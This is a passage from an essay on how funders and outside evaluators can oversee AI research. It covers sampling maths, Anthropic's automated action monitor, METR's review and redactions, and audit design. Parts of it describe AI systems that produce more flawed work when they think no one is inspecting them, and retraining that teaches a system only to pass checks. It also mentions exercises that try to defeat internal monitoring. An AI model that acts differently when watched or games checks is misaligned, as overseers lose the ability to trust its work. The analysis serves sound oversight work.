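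Suppose instead that a single output among the 100,000 is dangerous, for example because it contains instructions for making a pathogen more infectious. The funder has about a 0.3 per cent chance of finding it by checking the sample. Checking every output would raise the chance only to 50 per cent, because each check misses half of all flaws. A second, independent check of every output would raise it to 75 per cent.

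To stop rare harms, a funder needs to screen all the work, preferably before the system acts. Anthropic says an automated monitor checks every action by the systems on its internal platform, usually within seconds and before the action takes place. Raj reports that the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August, or more than 21,000. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, mainly for further automated review, and passes about 50 to people. At an hour each, reading all the flagged transcripts would occupy 2,500 full-time staff.

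Sampling could show how well such a screen works. If people read 300 randomly chosen transcripts that the software had cleared and found no problems, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all cleared transcripts contained a problem they would have recognised. This would detect a screen that regularly missed serious faults, but it would not rule out a rare disaster.

These calculations assume that the system behaves the same whether or not anyone is checking. Suppose 1 per cent of its work is flawed when it can tell that someone will inspect it, and 5 per cent is flawed otherwise. A funder that announces its inspections will estimate the rate at 1 per cent. The funder can avoid this error by drawing the sample after the work is finished, unless some tasks look like tests from the start. Kirgis and colleagues told their systems about the evaluation, partly because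 they think concealing one from capable models is increasingly impractical.

If a developer retrains a system whenever a check finds a flaw, the check may stop finding flaws even though some remain. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of flaw, one that the check always catches and one that it always misses. Retraining might remove every flaw of the first kind, so the next 598 checks would find nothing even though 0.5 per cent of outputs were still flawed. Keeping some checks out of training, as Chen and colleagues did with their hidden test, helps to show whether the system has improved or only learned to pass.

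### Outside evaluators of AI companies

The public and the government cannot see most of the research that AI companies do with their own systems, so they depend on intermediaries that can. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It had access to data on training, computing and unreleased models, and could interview staff.

METR accepted only part of Anthropic's account. In May, METR (2026) said that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.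 According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also said that the public version of the August risk report understated how much Anthropic's AI development was speeding up.

But Anthropic controlled what METR could publish. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that this had happened. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Both reasons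 are plausible, but a company with something to hide could give the same ones, and outsiders cannot tell whether that is the case here. Globaia's summary of METR's findings adds that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion.

METR relies on donations. METR's *Featured Research* says that it accepts no compensation for this work, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. This avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator still depends on companies for access, as an auditor depends on clients for fees. A company that finds the criticism too sharp can invite a different evaluator next time. Evaluators and developers also belong to the same small profession and share many assumptions about which risks matter. Capture could begin with an evaluator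 asking a narrower question or softening a sentence, as it can in a research council that depends on the scientists it funds. METR's public disagreements with Anthropic are evidence against capture so far.

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to go further and embed evaluators from several organisations inside the company. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that they would have access to systems and data comparable to that of employees. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. On 5 November McCandlish described METR's review as separate from the embedded evaluators and reported no findings from them. An embedded evaluator will hear about problems that never reach a report, but may also come to see the staff as colleagues. The value of the arrangement will depend largely on whether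 evaluators can publish without the company's permission.

On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that dislikes its auditor's conclusions can leave. Illinois instead requires outside audits of AI companies by law, which makes them harder to refuse. But if the company may choose and pay the auditor, as universities do for the single audit, the auditor still has a reason to be lenient.

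A government could weaken that reason by charging AI companies a fee and letting an independent office assign the evaluators. The Health Effects Institute, which government and the car industry fund jointly, is a partial precedent. The office could also decide disputes over redactions, so that a company would have to show it why a passage was dangerous to publish. The office would need good security, because evaluators who hold several companies' secrets are an attractive target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, though only for public models.

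Such an office could never read all of a company's research, but it could test the company's own monitoring. METR lists a March 2026 exercise of this kind, in which it tried to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring. Evaluators could plant 300 known violations among ordinary work records without telling the staff running the monitor. If the monitor caught all 300, the evaluators could be 95 per cent confident that it missed fewer than 1 per cent of violations of those kinds. The test would need no more evaluators if the company's output grew a hundredfold, but they would have to keep inventing new violations as the systems changed.
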